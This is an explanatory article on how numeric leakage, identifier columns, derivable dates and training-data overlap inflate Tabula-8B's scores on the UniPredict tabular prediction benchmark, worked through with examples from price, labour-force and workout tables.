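# Numeric Leakage and Format Shortcuts in Tabular Prediction Benchmarks for Language Models

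## How a table becomes a test for a language model

Tabular prediction is the task of predicting the value in one column of a table from the other values in the same row. For example, a hospital might use a patient's age and medical history to predict whether the patient is likely to have a stroke, or a lender might predict whether an applicant will repay a loan. For about two decades, the usual tools have been ensembles of decision trees, which have to be trained from scratch on each table. More recently, researchers have tried language models, writing each row as text and having the model supply the missing value. A language model trained further on tables in this form is called a tabular language model. It is attractive because it might apply what it learned from one table to the next and make use of what the column names mean.

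A model can score high on such a test without weighing several columns together. One column may nearly give the answer, a name or a date may reveal it, or the model may have learned only what form an answer takes. A shortcut is a way to reach the right answer without using the ability the test is meant to measure.

The uneven results of Tabula-8B, a tabular language model, raise the question of whether it relies on shortcuts. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (Gorla and Puduppully, 2026) reports that it predicted the correct range for Bitcoin's daily closing price 99.1% of the time. On the 64 yes/no tables in the same collection, its median advantage over always giving the more common answer was 2.5 percentage points. Yet Bitcoin's price is not usually considered easier to predict than which customers will cancel a phone contract. Part of the explanation is how researchers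 turn a row into a question and score the answer.

### One row, piece by piece

Each row of a table describes one thing, such as a patient, a trading day or a football match. The column whose value the model must predict is the target, and the remaining columns are the features. *Large Scale Transfer Learning for Tabular Data via Language Modeling* (Gardner, Perdomo and Schmidt, 2024), which introduced Tabula-8B, adds three conditions for calling data tabular: every value belongs to a named column, the values are of mixed types (numbers, dates, categories, free text), and the order of rows and columns carries no meaning. The paper also restricts the task to targets with a finite set of possible values, so every question has a list of options.

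Serialization converts a row to text. Tabula-8B's version turns each feature into a short sentence of the form "The X is Y" and puts these sentences inside a prompt template, whose wording is the same for every table. The Bitcoin table has one row per day, and its target is the closing price, in the column headed Close. The prompt for 27 May 2019 follows, with prices rounded here to two decimals.

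| Piece of the template | Content for 27 May 2019 |
|---|---|
| Prefix | Predict the value of Close: |
| Options | between 7697.92 and 20297.03; less than 764.11; between 764.11 and 7697.92; greater than 20297.03 |
| Features | The Date is 2019-05-27. The Open is 8674.07. The High is 8907.17. The Low is 8668.71. The Adj Close is 8805.78. The Volume is 27949840384. |
| Question | What is the value of Close? |
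| Options again | the same four ranges in the same order |
| Marker | a special token that ends the input |
| Answer, for the model to supply | between 7697.92 and 20297.03 |

Double vertical bars separate the options in the real prompt, and a second special token closes the answer. The options need not be in numerical order, as the example shows. "Adj Close" is the closing price adjusted for dividends and share splits.

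A prompt can also include solved examples. A few-shot prompt starts with several rows from the same table, each with its answer filled in, and ends with the row to be predicted. A 4-shot prompt has four such examples, and a zero-shot prompt has none. The examples are part of the text that the model continues, and they do not change its weights.

Gardner and colleagues let the model generate text freely after the input marker and count an answer as correct only if it exactly matches the right option, including the closing token. An answer such as "about 8,800 dollars" would be marked wrong even if the model had interpreted the row correctly.

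### How a number becomes a choice of four

Exact matching works for a target such as "yes" or "no" but not for a price, since no one expects a model to predict 8805.7783203125 to the last digit. Researchers therefore divide numeric targets into ranges. In a quartile task, the model picks one of four ranges, with boundaries chosen so that each contains about a quarter of the rows.

The method comes from *UniPredict* (Wang, Wang and Sun, 2023). In one example, the paper divides medical insurance charges, which run from 1,121 to 63,770, at 4,740, 9,380 and 16,600. The top range is far wider than the other three combined because most people's charges are low and a few are very high. A correct answer in that range only places the charge between 16,600 and 63,770, which would be of little use to an insurer. Likewise, every Bitcoin closing price between about 7,698 and 20,297 dollars counts as the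 same answer. Predicting a quartile is therefore easier than forecasting the price itself, even without shortcuts.

Gardner and colleagues use four ranges for testing. In training, they draw the number of ranges at random from three to eight and word the options in the same "less than", "between" and "greater than" style. Tabula-8B was therefore trained on many answers of this form before anyone tested it on a quartile task.

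### UniPredict, T4 and Tabula-8B

UniPredict is the name of both a model and a collection of datasets. Wang and colleagues wanted a single language model that could predict any target in any table, so they gathered 169 datasets from Kaggle, a website where people share data and compete at analysing it. They kept tables with usable descriptions and did not select by subject. The collection includes diabetes records, house sales, spam messages, Pokémon statistics and share prices. They capped each dataset at 7,500 rows and used nine-tenths of each for training. The model was a version of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and it output a probability for each numbered option.

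Many Kaggle tables come with no stated prediction problem. Wang and colleagues gave each table's description and column names to GPT-3.5, a commercial language model, and asked it to name the target or, if there was none, to choose a column. The instruction didn't address how the other columns related to the target, so a target chosen this way can have a feature that nearly duplicates it.

Gardner and colleagues reused the 169 datasets only for testing. They found that the original list labelled several numeric targets as categories (the published list marks the Bitcoin target as non-continuous, for example) and corrected the types by hand. Their paper has an unfilled placeholder where the number of corrections should be. They also warn against comparing their scores directly with the 2023 scores, partly because of these corrections and partly because Kaggle users keep updating some of the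 tables, including those of share prices.

The training set, T4 (The Tremendous TabLib Trawl), comes from TabLib, a collection of 627 million tables from GitHub and from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Filters for language, missing values, personal information, program code and other faults reduced the collection to about 4 million tables with 2.1 billion rows, or roughly 100 billion tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads). That was too many tables for anyone to choose the target columns by hand, so a program excluded unsuitable columns, such as dates, and picked one of the rest at random. When a table had both categorical and numeric candidates, the program picked a categorical one nine times in ten.

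Tabula-8B is Llama 3-8B, an open language model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, further trained on about 8 billion of those tokens. During this training, the model was scored only on predicting the answer, not the features. It could also look back at earlier rows of the same table while answering, which is practice for few-shot prompts. When Gardner and colleagues removed access to earlier rows in a smaller training run, extra examples stopped helping the model.

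Their main claim is that Tabula-8B's few-shot accuracy was 5 to 15 percentage points higher than that of XGBoost and TabPFN when each method had the same number of labelled rows, from 1 to 32. The comparison covered 329 datasets from five benchmarks, of which UniPredict is the largest. XGBoost is the best-known decision-tree method, and TabPFN is a neural network trained on artificial tables so that it could learn a small new one quickly. With no examples, where neither of the other methods can work, Tabula-8B scored 17 points above random guessing.

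Giving Tabula-8B and XGBoost the same number of rows still favors Tabula-8B, because XGBoost cannot read column names and has to learn from the rows alone. On the Bitcoin task, Gardner and colleagues report 99.2% accuracy for Tabula-8B with four examples and 24.7% for XGBoost, which is what blind guessing among four ranges would give. XGBoost reached 89.9% with 32 rows, and 100% when Wang and colleagues trained it on nine-tenths of their version of the table. The task is not hard for a method with enough rows to find the pattern, so the 75-point gap at four examples mostly reflects how little XGBoost can learn from four rows.

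### What counts as a good score

Accuracy is the share of test rows on which the prediction is right:

accuracy = correct predictions ÷ all predictions

On its own it reveals little, because some tables are lopsided. If 95 patients in 100 have had no stroke, a program that always answers "no" is right 95% of the time and has learned nothing about strokes. The accuracy of such a constant answer is the majority-class baseline:

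majority-class baseline = rows in the most frequent class ÷ all rows

Lift is the difference between the two, in percentage points:

lift = 100 × (accuracy − majority-class baseline)

A further measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for chance agreement in another way. Let *p*ₒ be the observed accuracy, and let *p*ₑ be the accuracy one would expect if the model gave out its answers in the same proportions but without regard to the rows. For each class, multiply the share of rows that truly belong to it by the share of predictions that name it, and add up the products to get *p*ₑ. Then

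κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Kappa is 1 for perfect prediction, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for anything worse.

On the stroke dataset in UniPredict, Gorla and Puduppully found that Tabula-8B was right on 94.9% of rows. The majority-class baseline is also 94.9%, so the lift is 0, and kappa is 0 as well. Because kappa is 0, *p*ₑ must equal the accuracy, 0.949. If *r* is the share of rows on which the model answered "no stroke", then *p*ₑ = 0.949*r* + 0.051(1 − *r*), which equals 0.949 only when *r* is 1. Allowing for rounding, Tabula-8B therefore answered "no stroke" for practically every patient.

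Gardner and colleagues compared each dataset's score with random guessing, which gets 50% on a yes/no question. Their stroke result, 97.7% on a sample of at most 128 rows, is nearly 48 points above that baseline, but XGBoost got 95.1% with four rows.

Lift can also understate a model's predictive ability. On a dataset of space missions, where the task is to predict the outcome of a launch, Tabula-8B's accuracy was 90.4% against a baseline of 90.3%, yet its kappa was 0.242. It must have predicted some of the less common outcomes correctly, with these gains offset by mistakes on the most common one. On a table of Uber journeys, lift was −8.7 points and kappa was still 0.167. The baseline also has an advantage over few-shot models because Gorla and Puduppully took the most frequent class from the test rows, whereas a model given four examples has to infer which class is most common. Zero lift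 therefore means that the predictions were no more accurate than always choosing the most common class, but they may still contain information about the correct answers.

### The scores by type of task

Gorla and Puduppully presented their re-examination at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They ran Tabula-8B on the UniPredict datasets with 4-shot prompts and greedy decoding. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, so repeat runs give the same answers. Four datasets failed to run, leaving 165, which they sorted into 64 binary tasks, 55 categorical tasks with named categories, and 46 quartile tasks. They also searched T4 for test rows and ran the same questions through related models that had never been trained on tables.

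The study tests one 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 on one of the five benchmarks that Gardner and colleagues used. Gorla and Puduppully call the extension of their findings to other tabular language models a conjecture, and their measurements do not show how a larger or newer model would do.

Tabula-8B's average accuracy over all 165 datasets was 63.4%, against an average baseline of 48.7%. The lift of 14.6 points looks less impressive when the results are broken down by type of task.

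| Type of task | Datasets | Mean lift (points) | Median lift (points) | Datasets without positive lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 64 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 30 |
| Categorical | 55 | 10.9 | −0.3 | 30 |
| Quartile | 46 | 35.6 | 32.9 | 5 |

The paper gives the quartile median as 32.6 in its main text and 32.9 in its appendix table. On 65 of the 165 datasets (39.4%), the model did no better than a constant answer, and 60 of those 65 are binary or categorical. An analysis of variance, the standard test for whether several groups share the same average, shows that differences this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (*F* = 30.8, *p* < 10⁻⁹).

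Gorla and Puduppully conclude that quartile tasks account entirely for the strong overall score. The medians support this conclusion better than the means do. Quartile tasks are 28% of the datasets and contribute about 68% of the total lift, and categorical tasks contribute another quarter. The categorical mean is far above the median because the model scored very high on a few tables and gained nothing over the baseline on more than half. It gained 85 points at naming a Pokémon's type, 78 at naming the weekday of an exercise session and 68 at naming the subject of an online course.

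Not all of the 65 failures were blind guessing. Kappa was below zero on 12 of those datasets and on no others. On the remaining 53, the predictions agreed with the truth better than chance in some cases and only as well as chance in others, such as the stroke table.

The median binary lift probably overstates the model's performance because UniPredict holds several versions of some well-known tables, which Gorla and Puduppully mention only in passing. Ten of the 64 binary datasets have 768 rows, eight features and a baseline of 65.1%. They are almost certainly ten uploads of the same table, the Pima Indians diabetes data. Tabula-8B's lift on them ranges from 2.6 to 6.3 points, so all ten sit just above the median and raise it. If the table counts once, the 30 datasets without positive lift become a majority of the remaining 55, and the median drops to just below zero. Such duplicates also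 weaken the analysis of variance, which treats every dataset as independent, but the gap between quartile tasks and the rest is too wide for this to change the conclusion.

Part of that gap comes from the measure, because quartile tasks have a baseline near 25% and so leave far more room for lift than a table where the constant answer is already right nine times in ten. But that room can't by itself explain accuracies of 99%. Eleven of the 20 best scores are on quartile tasks that use tables of share or cryptocurrency prices, each with a lift of more than 70 points. The other 35 quartile tasks still have a mean lift of about 24 points, so the price tables account for only part of the quartile advantage, though the most extreme part. Unlike the diabetes and stroke tables, the price tables have rows that already contain other prices from the same day.

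## Numeric leakage from columns that nearly state the answer

A model that has to choose a range for Bitcoin's closing price is given the day's opening, highest, lowest and adjusted closing prices in the same row. Gorla and Puduppully call the resulting shortcut numeric leakage. They point out that if a share opened at 603, a model can infer that it closed above 509 without having learned any general pattern. They apply the term to features that correlate highly with the target, but correlation alone isn't enough to identify which tables have the problem. It also matters how close the feature's value is to the target's, and whether the model should have had the feature at all.

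### What counts as leakage

Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues (2012), in *Leakage in data mining*, define leakage as the introduction of information about the target that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". They cite controversies over prediction contests in 2010 and 2011 as evidence that leakage was still a problem. Their approach starts by stating the model's goal explicitly. If the goal is a forecast, for example, a feature is illegitimate when nobody could know its value at the time of the forecast.

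Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found reports of leakage in 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 papers. Illegitimate features are one of the eight types of leakage in their classification. Their example is a study that predicted high blood pressure and included use of blood-pressure drugs as a feature. A doctor seeing a new patient would not have that information. If the doctor did have it, the prediction would be trivial, because people who take the drugs have usually already been diagnosed. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that the model can diagnose high blood pressure.

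A feature can be informative about the target in several ways, and only some of them are leakage. A copy contains the target itself, perhaps under another name. A close proxy is a different quantity that nearly determines the target, as blood pressure drugs do for high blood pressure. A strong but legitimate predictor gives a lot of information that the user would actually have, but it does not come close to determining the target.

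UniPredict has a good example of strong predictors in a table of school exam results. Wang and colleagues print one row, for a student who scored 59 in mathematics, 70 in reading and 78 in writing. The other columns are categories such as gender and parents' education, so the quartile target must be one of the three scores, and the other two are features. Tabula-8B scored 54.3% on this table against a baseline of 26.6%, and XGBoost scored 62.0% after training on nine-tenths of the rows. A student's other two scores help predict the target score, but they often differ from it by ten points or more, which is easily enough to put them in a different range.

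Numeric leakage is target leakage, or a near copy of the target, in a numeric feature whose value is close enough to the target's to identify the answer by itself. The values themselves must be close; correlation isn't enough. A monthly salary correlates perfectly with a yearly one, but a model that compared the monthly figure with yearly ranges would put almost everyone in the lowest range. A method with enough labelled rows could still learn where to divide the monthly figures. That would also be target leakage, but a model couldn't exploit it by copying.

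### One column picks the range

On 27 May 2019, the correct answer was the range from 7,697.92 to 20,297.03 dollars. The other cut point is 764.11 dollars. The table below shows the result when a model picks the range containing the value in a single numeric column and ignores everything else.

| Column | Value | Range it falls in | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 8,674.07 | 7,697.92 to 20,297.03 | yes |
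| High | 8,907.17 | 7,697.92 to 20,297.03 | yes |
| Low | 8,668.71 | 7,697.92 to 20,297.03 | yes |
| Adj Close | 8,805.78 | 7,697.92 to 20,297.03 | yes |
| Volume | 27,949,840,384 | above 20,297.03 | no |

Any of the four prices is enough to determine the answer. The day's prices span 238 dollars, and the nearest cut point is 971 dollars below the day's low, about four times that range.

To see how often such a rule fails, let *y* be the true closing price, *x* the value of the chosen feature, and bin(*v*) the range in which a number *v* falls. The one-column rule answers bin(*x*), so its error is the share of rows on which the two ranges differ:

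error = P(bin(*x*) ≠ bin(*y*))

The ranges differ only if a cut point lies between *x* and *y*. Suppose the two values are never more than *d* apart. Then a cut point between them must be within *d* of *y*, and every error falls on a row whose true value is close to a cut point. If the values are sometimes further apart, those rows need a term of their own:

P(bin(*x*) ≠ bin(*y*)) ≤ P(|*x* − *y*| > *d*) + P(*y* lies within *d* of a cut point)

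The inequality holds for any *d*. The rule is accurate when a small *d* makes both terms small, meaning the feature is nearly always close to the target and few targets are near a cut point. Price tables that cover many years fit this description well. Suppose Bitcoin's opening price on a given day is within 2% of its closing price. Copying Open can then give the wrong range only if the close is between about $749 and $780, $7,547 and $7,855, or $19,899 and $20,711.

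The opening and closing prices both lie between the day's lowest and highest, so if no cut point falls between Low and High, all four prices are in the same range. Open, High and Low can therefore give the wrong range only on days when the price crossed one of the three cut points.

Adj Close is an even better predictor of Close. Bitcoin pays no dividends and has no share splits, so the two columns should be identical. Gorla and Puduppully write that they are approximately equal. In all six price rows that they print with the exact answer (two from the daily Bitcoin price table and one from each of four other price tables), the two values match to the cent.

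Where Adj Close equals Close on every row, copying Adj Close scores 100%, slightly above Tabula-8B's 99.1%. The Bitcoin table has 3,228 rows, so if the test covered all of them, the model made about 29 mistakes. Gorla and Puduppully do not report where these mistakes fall. Mistakes close to the cut points would suggest that the model relied on Open or compared the numbers only roughly, while mistakes far from them would suggest that it sometimes picked the wrong column or failed to reproduce the right option.

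An exact copy may not be necessary. Wang and colleagues list six features for the Bitcoin table but only five for a table of Microsoft share prices, so the Microsoft table probably has no Adj Close column. Tabula-8B still scored 98.5% on it. If Adj Close is the missing column, deleting exact copies from a benchmark would leave this shortcut almost intact.

### A case outside the price tables

Tabula-8B scored above 90% on 12 of the 46 quartile tasks. Eleven are price tables, and the other is a table of data-science salaries from 2023. Tabula-8B scored 94.7% on the salary table, against a baseline of 27.3%. XGBoost scored 99.5% on it when Wang and colleagues trained the model on nine-tenths of the 3,755 rows. Seniority, job title and country don't determine pay that precisely, so such a score suggests that another column nearly gives the salary.

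Neither paper lists the columns, but the Kaggle table records each salary twice, once in the currency the employer paid in and once in US dollars. If one of these columns is the target, as a quartile task about salaries suggests, the other is presumably among the ten features.

When an employee is paid in dollars, the two numbers are the same and copying gives the right answer, but a salary in Indian rupees is many times the dollar figure, so copying it usually gives the wrong answer. For such rows, a model would also have to read the currency and make a rough conversion. Most rows in the salary table would then require only one column, and the rest would require two. This might explain why Tabula-8B did a little worse on this table than on the price tables, though the scores alone are not enough to confirm it.

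Other tables show that a target can be almost fully predictable without being easy for Tabula-8B.

| Quartile task | XGBoost trained on nine-tenths of the rows (%) | Tabula-8B with four examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin closing price | 100.0 | 99.1 |
| Data-science salaries, 2023 | 99.5 | 94.7 |
| US store sales | 99.8 | 67.4 |
| World's top billionaires | 99.6 | 55.7 |
| Dairy goods sales | 96.5 | 63.1 |

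The XGBoost scores come from Wang and colleagues and the Tabula-8B scores from Gorla and Puduppully, who may have used later versions of some tables, so small differences mean little. In the store, billionaire and dairy tables, the features evidently determine the target almost completely, but XGBoost needed many labelled rows to learn how. The link could be a formula, such as profit as sales minus costs, or a ranking. Someone's position in a list of the rich nearly fixes the range of their fortune, but a rank of 40 does not resemble a dollar amount. Tabula-8B scored close to perfect only on the price tables, where a model can copy the answer, and on the salary table, where it probably can for most rows. This pattern is consistent with copying but does not prove it, because the price tables are also widely available online, and Gorla and Puduppully found rows from several of them in the training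 data.

### Legitimate for which purpose?

Whether the Bitcoin columns are legitimate depends on how the prediction will be used. At the start of the day, a trader forecasting the closing price knows Open but not High, Low, Volume or Adj Close. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, calls the use of such unavailable columns feature leakage and distinguishes it from leakage through what a model has stored in its parameters. To prevent feature leakage, the survey calls for reconstructing the data exactly as they stood at the time of the decision, without later revisions. For example, data providers recalculate old adjusted share prices after each new dividend, so the adjusted price for a day in 2017 can depend on dividends paid in 2020.

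Suppose someone is repairing a damaged spreadsheet that is missing a few closing prices but has every other column. Copying Adj Close is the right way to fill the gaps, and it isn't leakage, because the user already has that column.

The spreadsheet task is tabular prediction as Gardner and colleagues define it, with every other column available, so Tabula-8B used nothing that it shouldn't have. Gorla and Puduppully object that the score does not reflect "learned price forecasting". They are right, but forecasting is a different task. The 99% score is a success at filling in spreadsheets, but it isn't evidence of forecasting skill, because in a forecasting task the other columns would leak the answer.

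Other papers also treat leakage as dependent on the purpose of the prediction. *Don't Push the Button!* (2024) defines a feature as spurious only *for a task T*. The background of a photograph, for example, is informative if the task is to tell day from night. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2023) describes a researcher who groups rows by their features and then uses the group numbers as the target. The target comes from the features, so predicting it only recovers the grouping rule. Yet the paper accepts the same set-up as valid when the aim is to assign new rows to the existing groups. Kapoor and Narayanan consider legitimacy so specific to each problem that they don't divide illegitimate features into subtypes. They ask researchers to say which features suit the task and to justify the choice from knowledge of the subject.

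A legitimate column can still make a task easy. Open is legitimate for the morning forecast, and it falls in the same range as the close unless the price crosses a cut point during the day. A trader with no insight into Bitcoin could usually be right by predicting that the close will be in the same range as the open. The definition of numeric leakage therefore includes near copies as well as illegitimate features. Illegitimate columns undermine the claim that a model could make the forecast in practice, while near copies, legitimate or not, undermine the claim that the model had to weigh several features to make it.

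### From one sufficient column to a score that is no evidence

The claim at stake for tabular language models is that they have learned to draw inferences from the features of an unfamiliar table. The argument that the Bitcoin score does not support this claim has five premises:

1. Adj Close falls in the same range as Close on every row of the Bitcoin table, or on nearly every row.
2. A rule that reads Adj Close and ignores the other features therefore scores about 100%.
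3. Tabula-8B scored 99.1%, which is no higher.
4. A score is evidence that a model has an ability only if a model without that ability would probably have scored lower.
5. The rule that reads Adj Close has no ability to combine features, and it scores at least as high as Tabula-8B.

It follows that the score is no evidence that Tabula-8B combines features.

Most of this argument is arithmetic. The claim about Adj Close rests on the nature of Bitcoin and on a few printed rows, and anyone with the table could check it quickly. Gorla and Puduppully describe the shortcut but do not report the accuracy of any one-column rule. Reporting it would have made their case on the price tables much stronger.

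The premise that carries the argument is the one about evidence. It follows from Bayes' rule, which says how much an observation should change one's opinion of two competing explanations:

odds after seeing the score = odds before × P(score | the model combines features) ÷ P(score | the model copies one column)

A model would score about 99% on the Bitcoin table whether it combined features well or copied one column. A high score there is about equally likely in either case, so it barely changes the odds that the model is combining features. On the exam table, a high score would be some evidence that it is, because copying another mark would often give the wrong range.

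Tabula-8B could be combining features on the Bitcoin table even though it doesn't need to. Gardner and colleagues suggest that having the High and Low columns side by side in a share-price table may help a model pool information from them. The accuracy score doesn't show whether the model is pooling or copying. To find out, researchers would have to remove or alter columns and see whether the answers change.

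The argument also applies to only one table at a time. It means the Bitcoin score shouldn't count as evidence of Tabula-8B's general ability, but it doesn't apply to the exam results, where no single column is enough to predict the answer.

Some benchmark makers have long screened for this problem. OpenML-CC18, another of the five collections on which Gardner and colleagues tested Tabula-8B, excludes any dataset that a single feature or a simple decision tree can predict perfectly. UniPredict had no comparable rule. The OpenML rule would exclude the Bitcoin table because of Adj Close. Without that column, however, the table might pass, because the rule excludes only perfect prediction and predictions from Open are presumably wrong on a few days.

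### Copying takes some skill

Finding the right column and comparing its value with the ranges is arguably an ability in itself. The model has to ignore the date and a trading volume in the tens of billions, recognise which columns are prices, and compare a number such as 8805.7783203125 with three cut points when the ranges are listed in scrambled order. It then has to reproduce the right option exactly.

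Not every method manages this, even with far more data. Wang and colleagues trained a simple neural network on nine-tenths of the Bitcoin table, and it scored 23.5%, no better than chance. They do not explain the failure, but it probably happened because the network received the columns on their original scales, where the huge volume figures outweighed the prices.

The reply is right that a high score on the Bitcoin table is informative. It shows that Tabula-8B can match a number in a row to a range in a list, whether by reading the row or with help from memory, which could be useful for checking or repairing spreadsheets. The model also had many chances to learn this from the randomly chosen target columns in its training tables. The selection rules that Gardner and colleagues describe in their main text concern only the target column, such as whether all its values are identical, so they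 would not exclude a target because another column nearly repeats it. On a table with such a column, copying would have been a reliable way to answer.

Matching a number to a range is a much smaller achievement than the one claimed for tabular language models, and it doesn't carry over to the tables people most want help with. A table of phone customers, for example, has no column that nearly states whether a customer will leave. To predict that, a model has to weigh contract length, monthly charge and other features, each only weakly informative. Skill at matching numbers to ranges is no reason to expect success at this, and Tabula-8B's low scores on yes/no tasks suggest that a model can have the first skill without the second.

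### XGBoost had the same columns

The XGBoost result seems harder to explain. XGBoost received the same columns as Tabula-8B, including Adj Close, yet with four labelled rows it did no better than blind guessing on the Bitcoin task. If one column gives the answer away, it seems XGBoost should have benefited too.

XGBoost had the same columns as Tabula-8B but less information. It doesn't use column names, so it can't infer from them that Adj Close resembles Close and Volume doesn't. It also treats the four answer ranges as plain labels and has to learn the boundaries between them from labelled rows. Tabula-8B's prompt contains all the column names and, in the answer options, the exact cut points, so a person with the same prompt could answer correctly without any examples.

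Four rows are too few to make up the difference. If they are drawn at random from four equally common ranges, the chance that they cover all four is 4! ÷ 4⁴, or about 9%. On average, they cover only 2.7. XGBoost cannot predict a range that is missing from its examples, so even if it used them perfectly, its accuracy would average no more than about 68%. In practice it would do worse, because a few scattered prices are not enough to locate the cut points precisely.

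With more rows, the cut points become easier to locate. A learner that already knew which column to use could place each cut point halfway between the nearest examples on either side. With *n* examples, it would misclassify about 1/(2*n*) of the rows per cut point on average. With 32 examples and three cut points, the total is about 5%, so the learner would score around 95%. XGBoost scored 89.9% with 32 rows. This rough calculation suggests that XGBoost's main difficulty was finding the column and the cut points, both of which were in Tabula-8B's prompt.

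In Wang and colleagues' results with nine-tenths of the rows, XGBoost also scored 100% on several tables of share prices, but only 24.0% on one table of Tesla shares and 26.2% on one labelled as Yahoo stock. FT-Transformer, a neural network designed for tables, scored 96.3% and 100% on these two. The information was clearly there, so XGBoost's low scores are more likely due to a fault in preparing its data than to a real difficulty with the task.

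The claim that Tabula-8B uses column names to decide what to copy is still an inference from how the two methods work. If it is right, Tabula-8B's advantage on price tables should shrink when the columns have meaningless names, and XGBoost should do much better if given the cut points. Gardner and colleagues replaced the names throughout UniPredict, but they report the average effect over many datasets, not the effect on the price tables alone. The 75-point gap between the two methods at four examples may exist only because Tabula-8B could read which column to use and where the ranges began and ended, while XGBoost had to discover both from four rows. Until someone runs the comparison on the price tables, the gap doesn't show that Tabula-8B is better at drawing inferences from several features.

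## Names, dates and definitions that reveal the target

Five of Tabula-8B's ten best scores on UniPredict are on price tables, where it could copy a number from another column. The other five are on tables whose answer is either yes/no or a named category, so there is no number to copy, but in at least four of them a single column can still determine the answer. The scores below come from Gorla and Puduppully.

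| Table | Majority-class baseline (%) | Tabula-8B (%) | Column that can settle the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bundesliga football seasons | 58.8 | 100.0 | unknown |
| US women's labour force | 56.8 | 99.6 | hours worked |
| Udemy online courses | 31.6 | 99.5 | course title |
| Peloton workouts | 21.2 | 99.4 | date |
| Pokémon | 14.0 | 99.0 | name |

For the Bundesliga table, Gorla and Puduppully do not say which column might be responsible. But Llama 3-8B, the base model for Tabula-8B, scored 94.5% on it with no further training. Either the row nearly reveals the answer or the model had already learned the history of German football.

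### Hours worked and the meaning of "labour force"

The labour-force table describes 753 married American women in 1975. The target, lfp, is 1 for a woman who was in the labour force and 0 for a woman who was not. This is part of what the prompt contains for two of them:

| Column | First woman | Second woman |
|---|---|---|
| Row number | 235 | 728 |
| Hours worked in 1975 | 1,640 | 0 |
| Hourly wage in 1975 (dollars) | 3.658 | 0 |
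| Wage reported in 1976 (dollars) | 3.25 | 0 |
| Age | 38 | 41 |
| Children aged 6 to 18 | 1 | 3 |
| Family income (dollars) | 12,500 | 77,000 |
| Family income without her earnings (thousands of dollars) | 6.5 | 77.0 |
| **Answer** | 1 | 0 |

A model given a woman's working hours can predict whether she works without learning how age, schooling, children and a husband's income affect participation, which is what an economist would want to know. *Labor Force Participation Data*, one of two R Documentation codebooks for the data, defines participation as "essentially wage > 0 or hours > 0". The other, *U.S. Women's Labor Force Participation*, uses the same column names as the prompt and lists 428 women with positive hours and 325 who did no paid work. A rule that predicts 1 whenever hours are above zero should therefore be right every time. Tabula-8B's 99.6% corresponds to three mistakes in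 753 rows.

Copying 1,640 would give a wrong answer because the target is 1, so this is not numeric leakage. The model has to connect hours with participation, either from the column names or from the solved examples. Four rows drawn at random include both answers about 86% of the time, and in those prompts the examples show that zero hours goes with 0.

Without the hours column, the table would still reveal the answer through the wage column, which R Documentation's *Female labor force participation* describes as an estimate from earnings and hours. Even without both columns, subtracting one income figure from the other gives the answer. For the first woman, 12,500 − 6,500 leaves 6,000 dollars, which is approximately her wage times her hours (3.658 × 1,640 = 5,999). For the second woman, the difference is zero. A search for one-column rules would miss this shortcut, even though it only determines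 whether a woman earned anything.

A version of the data with fewer columns comes closer to a fair test. R Documentation's *U.S. Women's Labor-Force Participation* describes a table that also covers 753 women but has only eight columns and omits hours. For women outside the labour force, it fills in an expected wage estimated from the other columns, so a zero no longer identifies them, though a method given many rows might still detect which wages fit the estimate exactly. The column names and yes/no labels match those of the copy that Gorla and Puduppully found in Tabula-8B's training data.

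### Row numbers and other identifiers

The labour-force prompt also begins with "The Unnamed: 0 is 235". Data software gives that label to a column with no heading, which often contains row numbers saved with the table. The row number appears to give the answer too. The codebook lists the 428 working women first and the 325 others after them, so only those numbered up to 428 worked. Rows 235 and 728 fit this pattern, as do the first 20 rows that Gorla and Puduppully print, all of which have the answer 1. They use the row number to match test rows with training rows but do not mention that it could also be a shortcut.

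Four examples are too few to show where the boundary lies, so Tabula-8B probably gained little from the row number when the hours were available. A method trained on several hundred rows could find the boundary easily. Shuffling the table first wouldn't prevent this, because each row keeps its number. The pattern would be useless outside this file, since the number given to a woman who joined the survey later would be unrelated to her work.

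Identifiers have also leaked the target in medical data. Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues report that in the 2008 KDD Cup, a data-mining contest on detecting breast cancer in X-ray images, the patient's identification number was a strong predictor of cancer. This was probably because the organisers had merged data from several sources with different proportions of cancer patients, and each source had its own block of numbers.

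The usual precaution is to delete such columns before testing. Mráz, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Benchmarking Foundation Models for Tabular Data With Text*, dropped every "Unnamed" column and checked their tables by hand for other identifiers. Such a column can also be harmless. If the labour-force file had been in random order, its row numbers would not have helped predict the target.

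### Weekdays that follow from dates

The task in the Peloton table is to name the weekday of each workout. One row has the date 11/30/2021, which was a Tuesday, so the instructor and other details are not needed to answer.

A model could calculate the weekday from the date. For example, 1 January 2021 was a Friday, and 30 November came 333 days later, which is 47 weeks and 4 days, so it was a Tuesday. The solved examples can shorten the calculation because each gives a date and its weekday. If one of them were a Friday workout on 26 November, the model would only have to count forward four days. It could also simply recall that 30 November 2021 was a Tuesday.

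To look for evidence of recall, Gorla and Puduppully searched T4, the source of Tabula-8B's training tables, for the workout identifiers, timestamps and instructor names. They found no Peloton rows, so the dataset was clean by the usual standard. They then searched for records containing both "2021-11-30" and "Tuesday" and found 844 in tables unrelated to exercise. They call this task leakage, meaning that the training data lacks the test rows but contains the facts needed to answer them.

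| Source of the matching records | Matches |
|---|---|
| Power-grid monitoring | 637 |
| Bus schedules | 91 |
| Transit delays | 38 |
| 4G network measurements | 24 |
| Prayer times | 1 |
| Meal-delivery platform | 1 |
| Other records with dates | 52 |

The 844 matches show that Tabula-8B could have learned this pairing, but they are weak evidence that the model relied on it. The count covers a single date. Three-quarters of the matches are readings from power grids, which log many rows a day, so the number of separate tables is probably much smaller. Tabula-8B also trained on only a small part of T4 and may have seen few of these records. Gorla and Puduppully did not check whether the model did better on dates that are common in T4 than on rare ones.

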